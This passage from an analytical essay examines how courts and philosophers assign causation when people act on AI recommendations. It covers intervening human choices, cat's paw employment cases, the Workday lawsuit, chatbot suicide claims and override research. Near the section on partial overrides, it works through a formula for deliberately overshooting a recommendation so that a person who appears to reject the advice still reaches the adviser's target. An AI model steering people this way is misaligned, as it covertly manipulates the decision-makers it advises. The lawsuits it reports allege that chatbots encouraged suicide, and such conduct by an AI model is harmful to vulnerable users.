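This argument concerns the harm that followed the refusal, such as the closure of the applicant's shop. Even if it succeeds, the recommendation may still have influenced the officer. In a discrimination claim, where the injury is the refusal itself, the vendor would have to argue that the officer's own judgement came between the recommendation and the refusal.

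### Why a choice might break the chain

The best-known defence of the first premise comes from Hart and Honoré, who based it on everyday speech and court decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out their view in three steps. First, a cause must at least be a necessary condition of its effect, or perhaps a NESS condition. Second, most of these conditions are background, and only two kinds can be causes: free, informed and voluntary human actions, and the abnormal conjunctions of natural events that people call coincidences. Third, an action or coincidence of either kind causes a result only if no other such action or coincidence comes between it and the result.

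In the encyclopedia's example, someone places a bomb next to a prison wall to free inmates, knowing that the blast will kill a guard on the other side. They light the fuse and leave, but the fuse goes out. A stranger then relights it for the pleasure of seeing an explosion, and the guard dies. Under the standard rules, the bomber did not legally cause the death, even though they foresaw this kind of death. The result would be the same if lightning had relit the fuse.

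Criminal law may rely on the same idea when it distinguishes accomplices from the people who commit the crime. If encouraging a murder counted as causing the death, the person who encouraged it could be convicted as a murderer in their own right, and the law would have less need for separate rules about accomplices.

The first premise is more plausible as a claim about responsibility than about causation. Without the bomb there would have been no explosion, whoever relit the fuse. Similarly, a recommendation can be a but-for cause of a shop's closure even if the officer chose freely. This is why courts treat intervening choices as a question of proximate cause.

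### What the later choice has to be like

Courts do not let every later choice relieve the earlier party of responsibility. The encyclopedia lists seven conditions that the later person must meet for their choice to do so. The table applies them to an officer who refuses a loan in good faith because the model recommended refusal.

| Condition for breaking the chain | Does the officer meet it? |
| --- | --- |
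| Acts after the earlier party | Yes |
| Does something causally significant for the harm | Yes |
| Acts independently of any motive the earlier party supplied | No |
| Is highly culpable, usually by intending the harm and sometimes by being reckless | No |
| Controls their own movements (is not asleep, in shock or under hypnosis) | Yes |
| Is not forced by threats, natural necessity or legal duty | Usually |
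| Is a responsible agent (not very young, insane or very drunk) | Yes |

The officer fails two of the conditions, so the second premise is usually false in the sense that the law requires.

Giving someone a false belief can supply a motive, even if the person already had the desire that the belief acts on. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago persuades Othello that his wife has been unfaithful, and Othello kills her. Othello already cared about fidelity, and Iago only gave him a false belief, but it would be strange to say that Othello acted independently of any motive Iago supplied. The vendor would therefore be reading "motive" too narrowly if it replied that the model supplied only information because the officer already wanted to avoid bad loans.

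The culpability condition is easier to apply. An officer who trusts a wrong debt figure may be negligent, but negligence alone does not break the chain. The vendor therefore cannot avoid responsibility just by showing that a more careful officer would have noticed the mistake.

Hart and Honoré's requirement that the choice be informed creates another problem for the vendor when the output is false. In the example of the stranger's car loan, an officer who believes the model's inflated debt figure does not know how much the applicant really owes, so the refusal is not an informed choice. The defence is therefore weakest when the output contains a factual error, which is also when an applicant has the clearest reason to complain.

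The defence can succeed, though. Suppose the officer recognises the applicant as a neighbour they have quarrelled with. The officer sees that the model's debt figure is wrong but refuses the loan out of spite, citing the recommendation as an excuse. They would not have dared to refuse without that excuse, so the recommendation is a but-for cause of the refusal. But it seems right to hold the officer responsible and not the vendor, because the officer acted on their own motive, knew the facts and meant to harm the applicant.

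### Inducing and advising

Hart and Honoré did not think that responsibility always stops at the last person to choose. In *Causation in the Law*, they treat separately the cases in which one person gives another a reason to act, for example by threatening, persuading or advising them. These cases have four features:

- The second person knows what the first said or did, and understands its significance.
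- It is at least part of the second person's reason for acting.
- The second person forms the intention to act only afterwards.
- The first person intends the second to do the act, except in cases of mere advice.

The exception for advice matters for AI systems because nobody at the vendor intends the bank to refuse this particular applicant. An officer who refuses because of the system's recommendation fits the description of someone acting on advice.

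The timing requirement excludes some outputs that count as causes under the NESS test. If the officer had already decided to refuse and the recommendation only reassured them, the recommendation was one of their reasons, and Wright would count it as a contribution. But it did not induce the refusal, because the officer's intention came first.

Hart and Honoré doubted that giving someone a reason to act is causing the act in the ordinary sense. Anyone who says that poison caused a death must accept some generalisation about what the poison does. But someone can truthfully say that an officer refused because of a recommendation without believing the officer would do the same next time.

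The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that reasons are causes. He pointed out that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not do it *for that reason*. For example, the officer may have read the recommendation and noticed the applicant's irregular income, but refused only because of the income. Davidson thought causation best explained the difference between the reason the officer merely had and the one they acted on. He replied to the point about generalisations that a causal claim requires some law to apply to the events, but the law could describe them in other terms, such as those of neuroscience.

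Davidson's argument seems right about whether advice can cause a decision. A court has to distinguish the reasons an officer acted on from those that were merely available, and it is natural to call this distinction causal. Hart and Honoré's category is still useful for deciding which advisers to hold responsible.

Asking whether the system induced the decision or supplied a motive for it works badly when nobody notices the influence. Suppose an officer refuses an application because the system's summary listed the applicant's debts before their income. The officer did not understand the significance of the order, so the summary did not induce the refusal, and it did not supply a motive either. On those points alone, the refusal would look like an independent choice, and a vendor would have a better defence the more subtly its system influenced people. The culpability condition prevents this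 result in most cases, because an officer who refuses in good faith does not break the causal chain, even if they act on their own motives.

### Biased supervisors and unbiased managers

The closest legal precedents for AI advice are cases in which managers act on biased reports from other people. American lawyers call these "cat's paw" cases, after a fable in which a monkey flatters a cat into pulling chestnuts out of a fire and then takes them.

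The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and an army reservist. A jury found in his favour, so the Court described the disputed facts as he did. Two of his supervisors resented his military duties. One gave him a disciplinary warning for breaking a rule that did not exist, and ordered him to report to a supervisor whenever he had no patients. The other later told Linda Buck, the vice president of human resources, that Staub had disobeyed this order. Buck, who had no hostility to reservists, reviewed his personnel file and fired him. When Staub complained that the first supervisor had invented the basis for the warning, Buck did not ask that supervisor about it.

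The jury awarded Staub $57,640. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the verdict because Buck had looked at other evidence and not relied blindly on the supervisors. The Supreme Court reversed, and Justice Scalia wrote that a decision-maker's use of judgement does not prevent an earlier person's act from being a proximate cause of the harm. Buck's judgement was also a proximate cause, but an injury can have more than one. Her judgement was not a superseding cause, because a superseding cause must have an independent origin and be unforeseeable.

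The Court was also concerned about how employers would respond to the opposite rule. An employer could keep a personnel official apart from the employees' supervisors, give that official the power to fire people, and ask the official to review each employee's file first. The employer would then be protected from liability even if biased supervisors had filled the file with false reports.

The hospital argued that an independent investigation should at least be a complete defence. The Court refused to adopt that "hard-and-fast rule". An employer is not liable if its investigation leads to a firing for reasons unrelated to the supervisor's biased act, but the employer must prove this. The biased report may still be a causal factor if the investigator considers it without establishing that the firing was justified apart from it. If the investigator relies on facts from the biased supervisor,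 the employer has in effect delegated part of the fact-finding to that supervisor.

A loan officer might read the whole file and think carefully about the applicant's business, but take the debt figure from a model's report. The officer's judgement is independent, but it depends partly on a figure the model supplied.

### What makes an investigation independent

Appeals courts have since decided cat's paw cases both ways, partly because the investigations differed. In the Tenth Circuit's *Parker v. United Airlines, Inc.* (2022), Jeannie Parker was a telephone agent who had taken protected family and medical leave. A supervisor recommended firing her for avoiding customers' calls. A manager held a meeting at which the supervisor played recordings of three calls. On one of them, Parker had talked to a customer for about four minutes and then stayed on the line for another 54. Her union representative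 had also listened to other calls and agreed there was a pattern. The manager fired Parker, and a second manager rejected her appeal.

The court assumed that the supervisor had acted in retaliation for the leave, but held that the managers' investigation broke the causal chain. It added that giving Parker a chance to respond would not have been enough by itself, because the investigation had to be independent.

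In *Lui v. DeJoy* (2025), the Ninth Circuit considered a review based only on documents. Dawn Lui, a postmaster of Chinese ethnicity, alleged that employees had made false complaints about her because of her race and sex. Another postmaster, Karen Bacon, reviewed the proposal to demote Lui and the employees' written complaints, and confirmed the demotion. Bacon never met the employees, and she believed their complaints even after a manager warned her that they were racially motivated. The court held that a jury could find that Bacon's decision was not "actually independent".

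The Tenth Circuit also ruled for an employee in *Byrnes v. St. Catherine Hospital*, described in Buchalter's *Franchise Frontlines* (2025). A doctor alleged that the hospital had fired him for reporting that another doctor had sexually harassed nurses. The investigators allegedly broke the hospital's own procedures and did not interview him, and the court held that a jury could infer a retaliatory motive. More recently, the Seventh Circuit ruled for the defendants in a case reported in the Illinois State Bar Association's *Golat v. Skwierawski* (2026), concluding that no rational jury could find that an allegedly biased recommendation was the proximate cause.

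The contrast between Parker's case and Lui's suggests a test for AI advice, which is whether the person checked the evidence behind it. The airline's manager had recordings of what Parker had done, while Bacon had only what the accusers had written. An officer who checks the applicant's bank statements is more like the airline's manager than one who only rereads the model's summary of them, who is more like Bacon however long they spend on it.

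### Reports that are true but selective

Checking the original evidence does not help if a supervisor has singled someone out but reports accurately what they did. This happened in the Sixth Circuit case *Gray v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company* (2025). Monica Gray had helped a colleague obtain a disability accommodation against the wishes of the colleague's supervisor, Joe Kyle. A few months later, Kyle filled in for Gray's own supervisor, who did not check timesheets. Kyle compared Gray's timesheets with her computer activity and reported three discrepancies to human resources. The company then checked its building-entry records, found that Gray had seven times recorded returning from lunch before she re-entered the building, and fired her.

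The court rejected Gray's claim that the people who fired her had themselves retaliated, since the records gave them a legitimate reason. But it allowed her claim based on Kyle's motives to go to a jury. There was evidence that Kyle had not examined the rest of the team in the same way, and the company never investigated anyone else. The court reasoned that an investigation will always confirm a report that is true but selective, so confirmation does not always break the causal chain (Hapner Law, 2026). The State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2025) notes that the court also did not treat such a report as always being the proximate cause.

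Judge Readler dissented. According to Insurance Business' *Sixth Circuit reopens State Farm retaliation case over timecard enforcement*, he argued that the building-entry records were separate grounds for firing Gray, unaffected by Kyle's bias. This is a reasonable reading of *Staub*, because the company found those records itself. But it looked for them only because of Kyle's report, and they concerned the same kind of misconduct. The majority's view seems better if others on the team were doing the same thing and nobody checked.

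The same problem could easily arise with an AI system. Suppose a bank's model flags loan applications for extra checks, and flags far more from one part of the city. An officer checks each flagged file against the original documents, finds real discrepancies in some, and refuses those loans. Applicants elsewhere have similar discrepancies, but nobody looks for them. Every check is independent and accurate, but the model is still the reason these applicants were refused loans while others were not. To discover this, the bank would have to check a sample of files the model did not flag.

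### What carries over to a system with no motive

Under *Staub*, the supervisor must have acted out of hostility, intended to bring about the firing or another adverse action, and proximately caused it. A credit model has no hostility and does not intend a refusal, so the first two requirements have no obvious equivalent unless a programmer deliberately designed the model to reject members of some group. In that case, the programmer's motive could take the place of the supervisor's.

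The Court distinguished motive from causation. It accepted that discrimination might be a "causal factor" in a firing if someone innocently relied on a report prompted by discrimination. But it thought calling discrimination a "motivating factor" would be a considerable stretch unless the person behind the report had intended the firing. A biased model could therefore be a cause of a refusal without satisfying a law that requires a discriminatory motive.

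The Court's reasoning about proximate cause does not depend on hostility in the same way. A vendor sells a model for people to use its recommendations, so it can foresee that an officer will follow one. If Buck's judgement was not a superseding cause, the officer's probably isn't one either.

There are two reasons to be cautious about applying *Staub* to vendors, though. The supervisors in *Staub* were agents of the employer being sued, while a vendor is a separate company. The supervisors also intended the result, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records an old maxim that no harm is too remote if someone intended it. A claimant suing a vendor usually can't show either agency or intent. This may help explain why Arroyo's mother lost the CoreLogic case even though *Staub* and the Second Circuit both described proximate cause as a direct relation between conduct and injury.

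### Mobley and the difference between taking part and following orders

The Workday lawsuit avoids the problem of motive by relying on a different kind of discrimination claim. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) sets out its history. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's platform. He received only rejections, often within minutes and often before anyone at the employer had opened his file. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

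In July 2024 the court dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination. It allowed his claims of disparate impact, which concern practices that disproportionately exclude a protected group, whatever the motive. The main federal law on employment discrimination covers "any agent" of an employer, and the court accepted that Workday could be one. It reasoned that Workday's software was participating in decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than applying employers' criteria "in a rote way". It also saw nothing in the law that distinguished delegating a task to software from delegating it to a person.

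This distinction is about whose judgement the software applies, not whether its output causes a rejection. Suppose one program rejects every applicant without a driving licence, a rule the employer set. Another rejects applicants whose score from the vendor's model is too low. If nobody reviews the results, each program's output is a but-for cause of the rejections. But the employer chose the first criterion, while the vendor's model supplied the second. Many products probably fall in between, because the employer chooses the criteria and the vendor decides how to weigh them.

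Chang would distinguish vendors that take a substantive part in decisions from those that merely supply a tool, such as a database without scoring. On this view, Workday takes a substantive part, while CoreLogic's search of criminal records is probably closer to a mere tool.

The court's reasoning resembles Justice Alito's separate opinion in *Staub* more than the majority's. Alito thought an employer whose official merely approves other people's recommendations has delegated the decision to them. But he did not think a decision-maker delegates a decision by believing a source, just as a judge does not delegate a verdict by believing a witness. A model could play either role, depending on whether the employer treats its output as a decision or as evidence.

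When the software rejects an applicant before anyone opens the file, no later choice can break the chain. Workday could still argue that a recruiter's choice breaks it if the recruiter considers a recommendation before deciding. But the court's description of the alleged injury in May 2025 may avoid that argument. The court allowed older applicants from across the country to join the age-discrimination claim together because Workday's recommendations had allegedly required them all "to compete on unequal footing". If that is the injury, it happens before any recruiter makes a choice. An applicant who wants compensation for losing a particular job would presumably still have to connect the recommendation to the rejection.

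The group could be very large, since Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In July 2025 the court extended the claim to features from HiredScore, which Workday had bought. Workday later argued that the federal age-discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. The court disagreed, and in March 2026 Workday asked for permission to appeal early. The ruling on California law followed in June 2026.

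### Chatbots, suicides and crimes

In several lawsuits against chatbot companies, the later choice is the user's decision to end their life or commit a crime. The defence that a person's choice broke the chain looks stronger here than in the loan example, because the user's act is deliberate and, if it is a crime, highly culpable.

Courts have often treated suicide as an intervening act, but not when someone else's wrong had impaired the person's judgement. In the English case *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), a factory worker became severely depressed after an accident at work and killed himself almost six years later. The House of Lords held the employer liable for his death, because the accident had caused his depression and he had not made a fully voluntary, informed choice.

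The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI designed it to make users emotionally dependent. If the allegations are true, his choice may fail two of the conditions for breaking the chain, because the chatbot supplied part of his motive and he was young and unwell.

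In its November 2025 response, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. The company pointed to Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts, which suggests that the death might have happened anyway, or at least that the chatbot did not create the intention. This argument is mainly about factual cause. OpenAI also argued that Raine had misused the product, which matters for proximate cause and shared fault, but only if the company could not reasonably have expected the misuse. It added that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than a hundred times. Those messages bear on whether the chatbot encouraged him at all, but they do not cancel the effect of other messages that did encourage him.

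In a similar case in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's suicide to proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could consider causation.

Another Florida lawsuit concerns the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting. OpenAI has asked the federal court to dismiss her claim, arguing that it had no way of knowing about the shooter's plans and no duty to warn anyone.

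Whether ChatGPT encouraged the shooter and whether OpenAI should have warned someone are separate issues. Encouragement would be an output that reached the shooter and might have given him a reason to act. If he had already decided on the attack, the output could not have induced him in Hart and Honoré's sense, although it might still have strengthened his resolve or helped him plan. A failure to warn would matter because other people might have stopped him if they had known. OpenAI's argument that it had no duty to warn could defeat that part of the claim even if a warning would certainly have prevented the shooting.

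### California's rule on autonomous AI

Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts compares this defence with one that Air Canada raised in a 2024 Canadian case. After its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". The tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline responsible.

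The Californian law does not make companies strictly liable for harm that involves AI. Claimants still have to prove causation, and defendants can still dispute it, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or point to other people's fault.

The law therefore treats an AI system's autonomy differently from a person's. If an applicant sues over a wrongful refusal, neither the bank nor the vendor can escape liability by arguing that the model acted on its own, even if the bank could not see how the model worked. But the vendor can argue that the officer made a free and informed choice, and a chatbot company can make the same argument about a user.

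## When the person overrides the advice

Suppose the bank's model recommends granting a loan, but the officer refuses it because the applicant's shop is losing customers. The officer had reached this view before opening the model's report, so A = 0, H = 1 and D = H. Every test agrees that the recommendation did not cause the refusal:

| Test | Why the recommendation to grant is not a cause |
| --- | --- |
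| But-for | The officer would also have refused with no recommendation, or with a recommendation to refuse |
| NESS | The officer's view is sufficient by itself, and the recommendation completes no sufficient set |
| Counterfactual NESS | No chain of causes leads from the recommendation to the refusal |
| Halpern-Pearl | The refusal does not depend on the recommendation, whatever values the other variables have |
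| Substantial factor | The officer gave the recommendation no weight, and it did not affect the chance of refusal |

The answer is the same if the officer refuses whenever the model recommends refusal or they favour it themselves (D = max(A, H)). The model's recommendation could then cause a refusal only if it was to refuse.

Some experts seem to decide largely in this way. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports an experiment in selective US college admissions (n = 19,545). Beside each application, officers saw a score from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random. A more favourable score barely raised an applicant's chance of admission, even when the models disagreed substantially. The experiment compared one score with another, so it doesn't show what the officers would have done with no score.

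An override shows only that the decision differs from the recommendation. The decision may still depend on the recommendation, or on the system's earlier outputs.

### Meeting the model partway

Suppose an applicant asks for 20,000 and the officer, deciding alone, would lend all of it. The model recommends 10,000, and the officer settles on 16,000. Psychologists measure this kind of partial override by the weight on advice:

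weight on advice = (final choice − initial choice) / (advice − initial choice)

Here the weight is (16,000 − 20,000) / (10,000 − 20,000) = 0.4. A weight of 0 means the person kept their original estimate, 1 means they adopted the advice in full, and a negative weight means they moved away from the advice.

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured the weight that 400 South Korean employees gave to AI advice about pensions. The participants divided a hypothetical balance among eleven investment products, saw an AI model's recommended portfolio, and could then revise their choice. About 81% revised it. Of these participants, 95% moved towards the recommendation and 4% moved away. The average weight on advice was 0.51 among those who revised and 0.41 among all participants.

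People may change their minds on a second look regardless of the advice, so these weights could overstate its influence. To check for this, the researchers randomly gave participants either an aggressive or a conservative recommendation. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations appeared in the final portfolios, which second thoughts cannot explain. The advice came from early 2024 models. Adding a short explanation had no detectable effect on how closely people followed it.

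Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, also found that the 69 participants in a forecasting game moved partway towards advice. When participants saw two recommendations, one labelled as from a company's AI system and one as from a personal AI assistant, they gave some weight to each and kept roughly one-third of the weight on their own first forecast.

Banks routinely make partial overrides. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) describes how loan managers adjust a borrower's preliminary risk rating to reach the final one, a practice lenders call "notching". The weight on advice can't be calculated from the records alone, because they can show how far a manager moved from the preliminary rating but not what rating the manager would have given without seeing it.

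If the bank describes its decisions only as "granted" or "refused", the recommendation's influence no longer shows. The officer would have lent something with or without the recommendation, so it is not a but-for cause of the decision to lend. Under the NESS test, it might at most be one more ground for lending, which is the opposite of the applicant's complaint.

The recommendation is a cause under both tests when the variable is the loan amount. Let X be that amount, h the amount the officer would lend alone, and a the amount the model recommends. Then X = 0.6h + 0.4a = 16,000. Without the recommendation, X would have been 20,000, so the recommendation is a but-for cause of the smaller loan. It is also a NESS cause, because the officer's view and way of weighing advice are sufficient for a loan of exactly 16,000 only together with the recommendation.

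Wright's pink suspenders example showed that adding details to a result can turn irrelevant things into causes. The amount is a much safer detail to add, because the applicant is complaining about the missing 4,000. A yes-or-no variable would also work if it recorded whether the applicant received the full 20,000.

The whole 4,000 shortfall depends on the recommendation, so the weight of 0.4 does not mean that the recommendation caused 40% of it. With the same weight, a recommendation to lend nothing would have reduced the loan by 8,000.

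An adviser who expects a partial override can also allow for it. Liu and Sinchaisri derive the best recommendation for an adviser who wants to steer a decision towards a target. When there is no second adviser, their formula amounts to overshooting the target by

(weight on own view / weight on advice) × (target − own view)

Suppose the vendor wants the officer to lend 14,000. That target is 6,000 below the officer's own figure of 20,000, so the recommendation should overshoot the target by 1.5 × 6,000 = 9,000, to 5,000. The officer gives this a weight of 0.4 and lends 14,000. The officer appears to have rejected most of the advice, but the loan is the size the vendor wanted.

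### Doing the opposite

An officer may also refuse a loan *because* the model recommended granting it. Suppose the officer was inclined to grant the loan, but resents the model and wants to show who is in charge. The officer therefore does the opposite of what the model recommends (D = 1 − A). If the model had recommended refusal, or made no recommendation, the officer would have granted the loan, so the recommendation to grant is a but-for cause of the refusal. It is also a NESS cause, because together with the officer's resentment it was sufficient for the refusal.

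Advice can provoke reactance, Jack Brehm's 1966 term for the urge to win back a freedom that seems under threat. *Reactance to Recommendations* (Fitzsimons and Lehmann, 2004) reports an experiment in which students chose among four granola bars, two of which were clearly better than the others. When a health magazine advised against one of the better bars, 93% of students chose it, compared with 71% when the magazine recommended it. When the advice came from someone at a shopping-mall taste test, its direction made almost no difference (59% and 60%). In a later experiment about cars, the effect appeared only among students who scored high on a reactance questionnaire. Of these, 92% chose the car when an expert magazine advised against it, compared with 47% when the magazine recommended it.

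The evidence that people react this way to AI is weaker. In *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?* (Gorny, Groos and Strobel, 2024), people divided money with a stranger, some of them after seeing an AI system's prediction of the range their gift would fall in. Overall, participants showed no significant tendency to give an amount outside that range, but those who scored high on reactance tended to give less than predicted. However, participants saw predictions rather than advice, and people may resent a prediction of their behaviour more.

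*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) tested whether experts became less willing to accept AI advice because earlier disagreements had annoyed them. Acceptance fell further among experts who had experienced fewer disagreements, the opposite of what we would expect if annoyance were the cause.

Vanity can have a similar effect to resentment. In an online experiment reported in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025), participants disregarded AI advice because of how they thought others would see them, even when those opinions had no effect on their pay. If an officer with this motive falls back on their own view, D = H and the recommendation is not a cause. If they choose something different from the recommendation to look independent, it is a cause. The bank's records could look identical in both cases.

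Colorado's rules would handle the second officer's case badly. They treat a decision inconsistent with the output as evidence that the output did not materially influence it, but here the output's influence caused the inconsistency. The vendor faces little risk from this kind of causation, since nothing was wrong with its recommendation.

### Too many false alarms

An override can also result from the model's earlier outputs about other applicants. Suppose the model correctly flags a payslip as forged, but the officer dismisses the warning without reading it and grants the loan. This warning did not cause the decision, because the officer would have granted the loan without it. But the officer stopped reading warnings because so many earlier ones were wrong.

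Even a fairly accurate model can produce mostly false alarms if the problem it is meant to detect is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applications contain a forged payslip. The model flags 90 of these and 5% of the other 9,900, or 495. About 85% of its 585 warnings are false.

Hospitals have the most experience with this problem, which clinicians call alert fatigue. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites research in which 85% to 99.4% of clinical alarms were invalid, and other research showing that false alarms slow the response to real ones. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* examined hospital records in which staff saw 850,672 medication alerts in 2023 and overrode 98% of them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding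 can become a habit, causing clinicians to miss alerts that could prevent harm.

However, a high override rate does not prove that fatigue is the cause. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an alert may be a duplicate, or that the clinician may know of an exception or have made a justified decision.

Many of the overrides in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* were probably justified exceptions. The alerts were about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break such drugs down. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%), but the rate was 60% for patients who had taken such a drug before and only 4% for the rest. Clinicians who were too tired of alerts to read them would not distinguish between the two groups so sharply.

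People sometimes override an alert without rejecting its advice. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times out of 1,243. The reason they selected most often, 283 times, was that they would repeat the blood pressure measurement. If the alert prompted them to do this, it affected the patient's care even though the records count it as overridden.

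Blaming an override on the system's record requires showing that the person would have heeded the same warning from a system with a better record. The available evidence doesn't show this. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a survey of British nurses in which those who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. But busy wards may produce both more alerts and more overrides. Timing also matters. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reports from interviews that staff typically dismissed alerts that appeared just as they opened a patient's chart for another purpose, and they might have done so even if the system had a perfect record.

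Suppose better evidence in the loan example shows that this officer stops reading warnings after 150 false alarms, and the model has produced 200. The false alarms as a group are a but-for cause of the override, but no single one is. Each is still a NESS cause, like the discharge from each of the twenty-six mills, because it is a necessary element of a sufficient set that contains 149 others.

If the complaint is that the vendor's model was faulty, the comparison is with a sound model, which would also have produced some false alarms. If a sound model would have produced 160 false alarms, the officer would have stopped reading anyway, so the fault would not be a but-for cause of the override. If it would have produced 100, the officer would still have been reading.

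### Running out of time

Checking a recommendation takes time that the officer could have spent on the rest of the file. Suppose the officer has thirty minutes for each application. The model recommends granting the loan and gives a long explanation. The officer spends twenty minutes checking the explanation, finds that it relies on out-of-date sales figures, and rejects the recommendation. In the remaining ten minutes, the officer does not get to a letter about the shop's large new contract, and refuses the loan. Without the recommendation, the officer would have read the letter and granted the loan.

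The recommendation is a but-for cause of the refusal when compared with no recommendation, but not when compared with a recommendation to refuse that would have taken just as long to check, because the officer would still have missed the letter. To represent this influence, a structural model therefore needs a third value of A for "no recommendation", in addition to "grant" and "refuse". This influence also fails Puppe's test, because the officer never accepted the recommendation as a reason for refusing.

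The officer might have spent less time evaluating the advice if it had come from a person. In the two experiments in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, participants generally took longer to evaluate advice from an AI system than from a person, apparently because they were more cautious about the AI system's advice. This effect would matter only if the extra time kept the officer from reaching the letter.

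### When the warning was right

Suppose again that the officer ignores a correct warning about a forged payslip and the borrower never repays the loan. The officer's decision is a but-for cause of the bank's loss, because the bank would have lost nothing if the officer had refused the loan. That alone does not make ignoring the warning a fault, even if jurors are inclined to treat it as one.

Whether the officer was at fault for ignoring the warning depends on what the officer knew and how hard the warning was to check. With the figures above, someone who investigated every warning would make 585 checks to find 90 forgeries. Ignoring the warnings is careless if each check is a five-minute call to an employer and each forgery costs the bank thousands, but it may be reasonable if each check takes two days and the loans are small.

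An officer's confidence in their own judgement is a poor excuse. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, 27% of participants believed that their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI system's, but this was true of only 3%. Those who wrongly believed it also moved less towards the advice. (The researchers asked about this after the final choice, so some participants may have been justifying what they had already done.)

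Even if the officer was careless, the carelessness may have made no difference. The forger might have listed an accomplice's number as the employer's, and the accomplice would have confirmed the payslip. Checking would then not have prevented the loss, just as proper treatment in *Barnett* would have come too late to save the night-watchman. In that case, the failure to check did not cause the loss, although the decision to lend did.

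If false alarms from the bank's model led the officer to ignore its warnings, those false alarms can be a cause of the loss together with the officer's decision. The vendor will point out that the model gave the right warning, which answers a complaint that it failed to detect the forgery but not a complaint about the false alarms.

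## When the person approves without review

People who supervise AI systems can easily become "mere rubber stampers" (Verfassungsblog, 2025), especially if the system is complex. In the loan example, suppose the officer signs whatever the model recommends, so the decision always matches the recommendation (D = A). The model wrongly recommends refusing an applicant, and the officer signs the refusal without opening the file.

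The recommendation and the signature both caused this refusal. If the model had recommended granting the loan, the officer would have signed that instead, and if the officer had not signed, the application would still be pending. Each is therefore both a but-for cause and a NESS cause. So the officer is wrong to claim that only the software caused the refusal, and the vendor is wrong to claim that only the officer did.

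### Why people say that the system decided

Many people would still say that the system made this decision, and they are partly right. If we distinguish granted loans from pending applications, we can see that a different recommendation would have led to a loan, while withholding the signature would only have left the application pending. The applicant wants to know why the bank refused the loan instead of granting it. The signature doesn't explain that, because the officer would have signed either way.

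Suppose the officer signs 100 decisions in a day, of which 30 are refusals. Someone could tell who got a loan from the recommendations, but not from the signatures, since all 100 decisions have one. Some measures of influence are based on this kind of information, and by those measures the signature would have no influence. The signature is like the oxygen around Mill's match, which is necessary for the flame but is there whether or not anyone strikes the match.

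If a colleague reads every file and catches the model's mistakes, though, the officer's habit does explain why this applicant suffered from a mistake and the colleague's applicants did not. "The system decided" is a good explanation of why some applicants got loans and others didn't, but not of why the bank let a mistake through.

### Whether reading the file would have helped

The applicant's complaint is about an omission, the officer's failure to read the file, rather than the act of signing the refusal, since there is nothing wrong with signing a refusal after a proper review. A court that requires the harm to depend on the fault will therefore ask what would have happened if the officer had read the file first.

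When the model mistakenly recommends refusal, the refusal goes through unless the officer reads the file and a careful reader would notice the mistake. If the model has counted a stranger's car loan, and the loan agreement in the file shows the stranger's name, the officer's failure to read the file is a but-for cause of the refusal. If a credit agency has recorded a missed payment by accident, and nothing in the file contradicts it, the failure to read is not a but-for cause, because an officer who read the file would have signed anyway. Similarly, the hospital in *Barnett* would have treated the night-watchman too late to save him.

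Often nobody can be sure what a careful reader would have noticed, and civil courts generally decide on what is more likely than not. Suppose careful readers notice this kind of mistake 30% of the time. An applicant with no other evidence will lose in court, because reading the file would probably have changed nothing. If the bank skips the review in 1,000 such cases, all 1,000 applicants will lose for the same reason, even though skipping it caused about 300 wrongful refusals.

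The percentage also depends on when the officer sees the recommendation. *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions* (Mayrhofer, 2025) describes an experiment in which doctors' diagnoses were right about 77% of the time without AI advice, but only about 55% when the advice was wrong. So the applicant has a better case if the bank's rules required officers to form a view before seeing the recommendation.

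The European Commission seems to have underestimated how hard this is to prove. In 2022 it proposed a directive to make it easier for people to sue over harm involving AI. The introductory text suggested that the directive would not cover harm from a person's own assessment if the AI system had only given advice, because a claimant could trace such harm to a human act. Mayrhofer agrees that claimants can usually do this, but says the hard part is showing that the person was careless and that proper care would have prevented the harm. A refused applicant can easily show that an officer signed the letter, but to show what a review would have found, they need to know about the model, the file and the bank's procedures. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

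### Two missing checks

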